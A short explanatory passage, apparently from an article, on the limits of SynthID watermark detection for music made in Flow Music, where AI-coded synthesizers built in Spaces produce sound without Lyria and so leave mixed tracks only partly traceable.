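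SynthID may not cover everything people make in Flow Music, either. A synthesizer built in Spaces runs on code written by an AI, but it calculates its own sound without Lyria, so its output presumably has no watermark. If a producer plays that synthesizer over a Lyria 3.5 song, the detector might find the watermark in the mix but could not show which parts the producer played.
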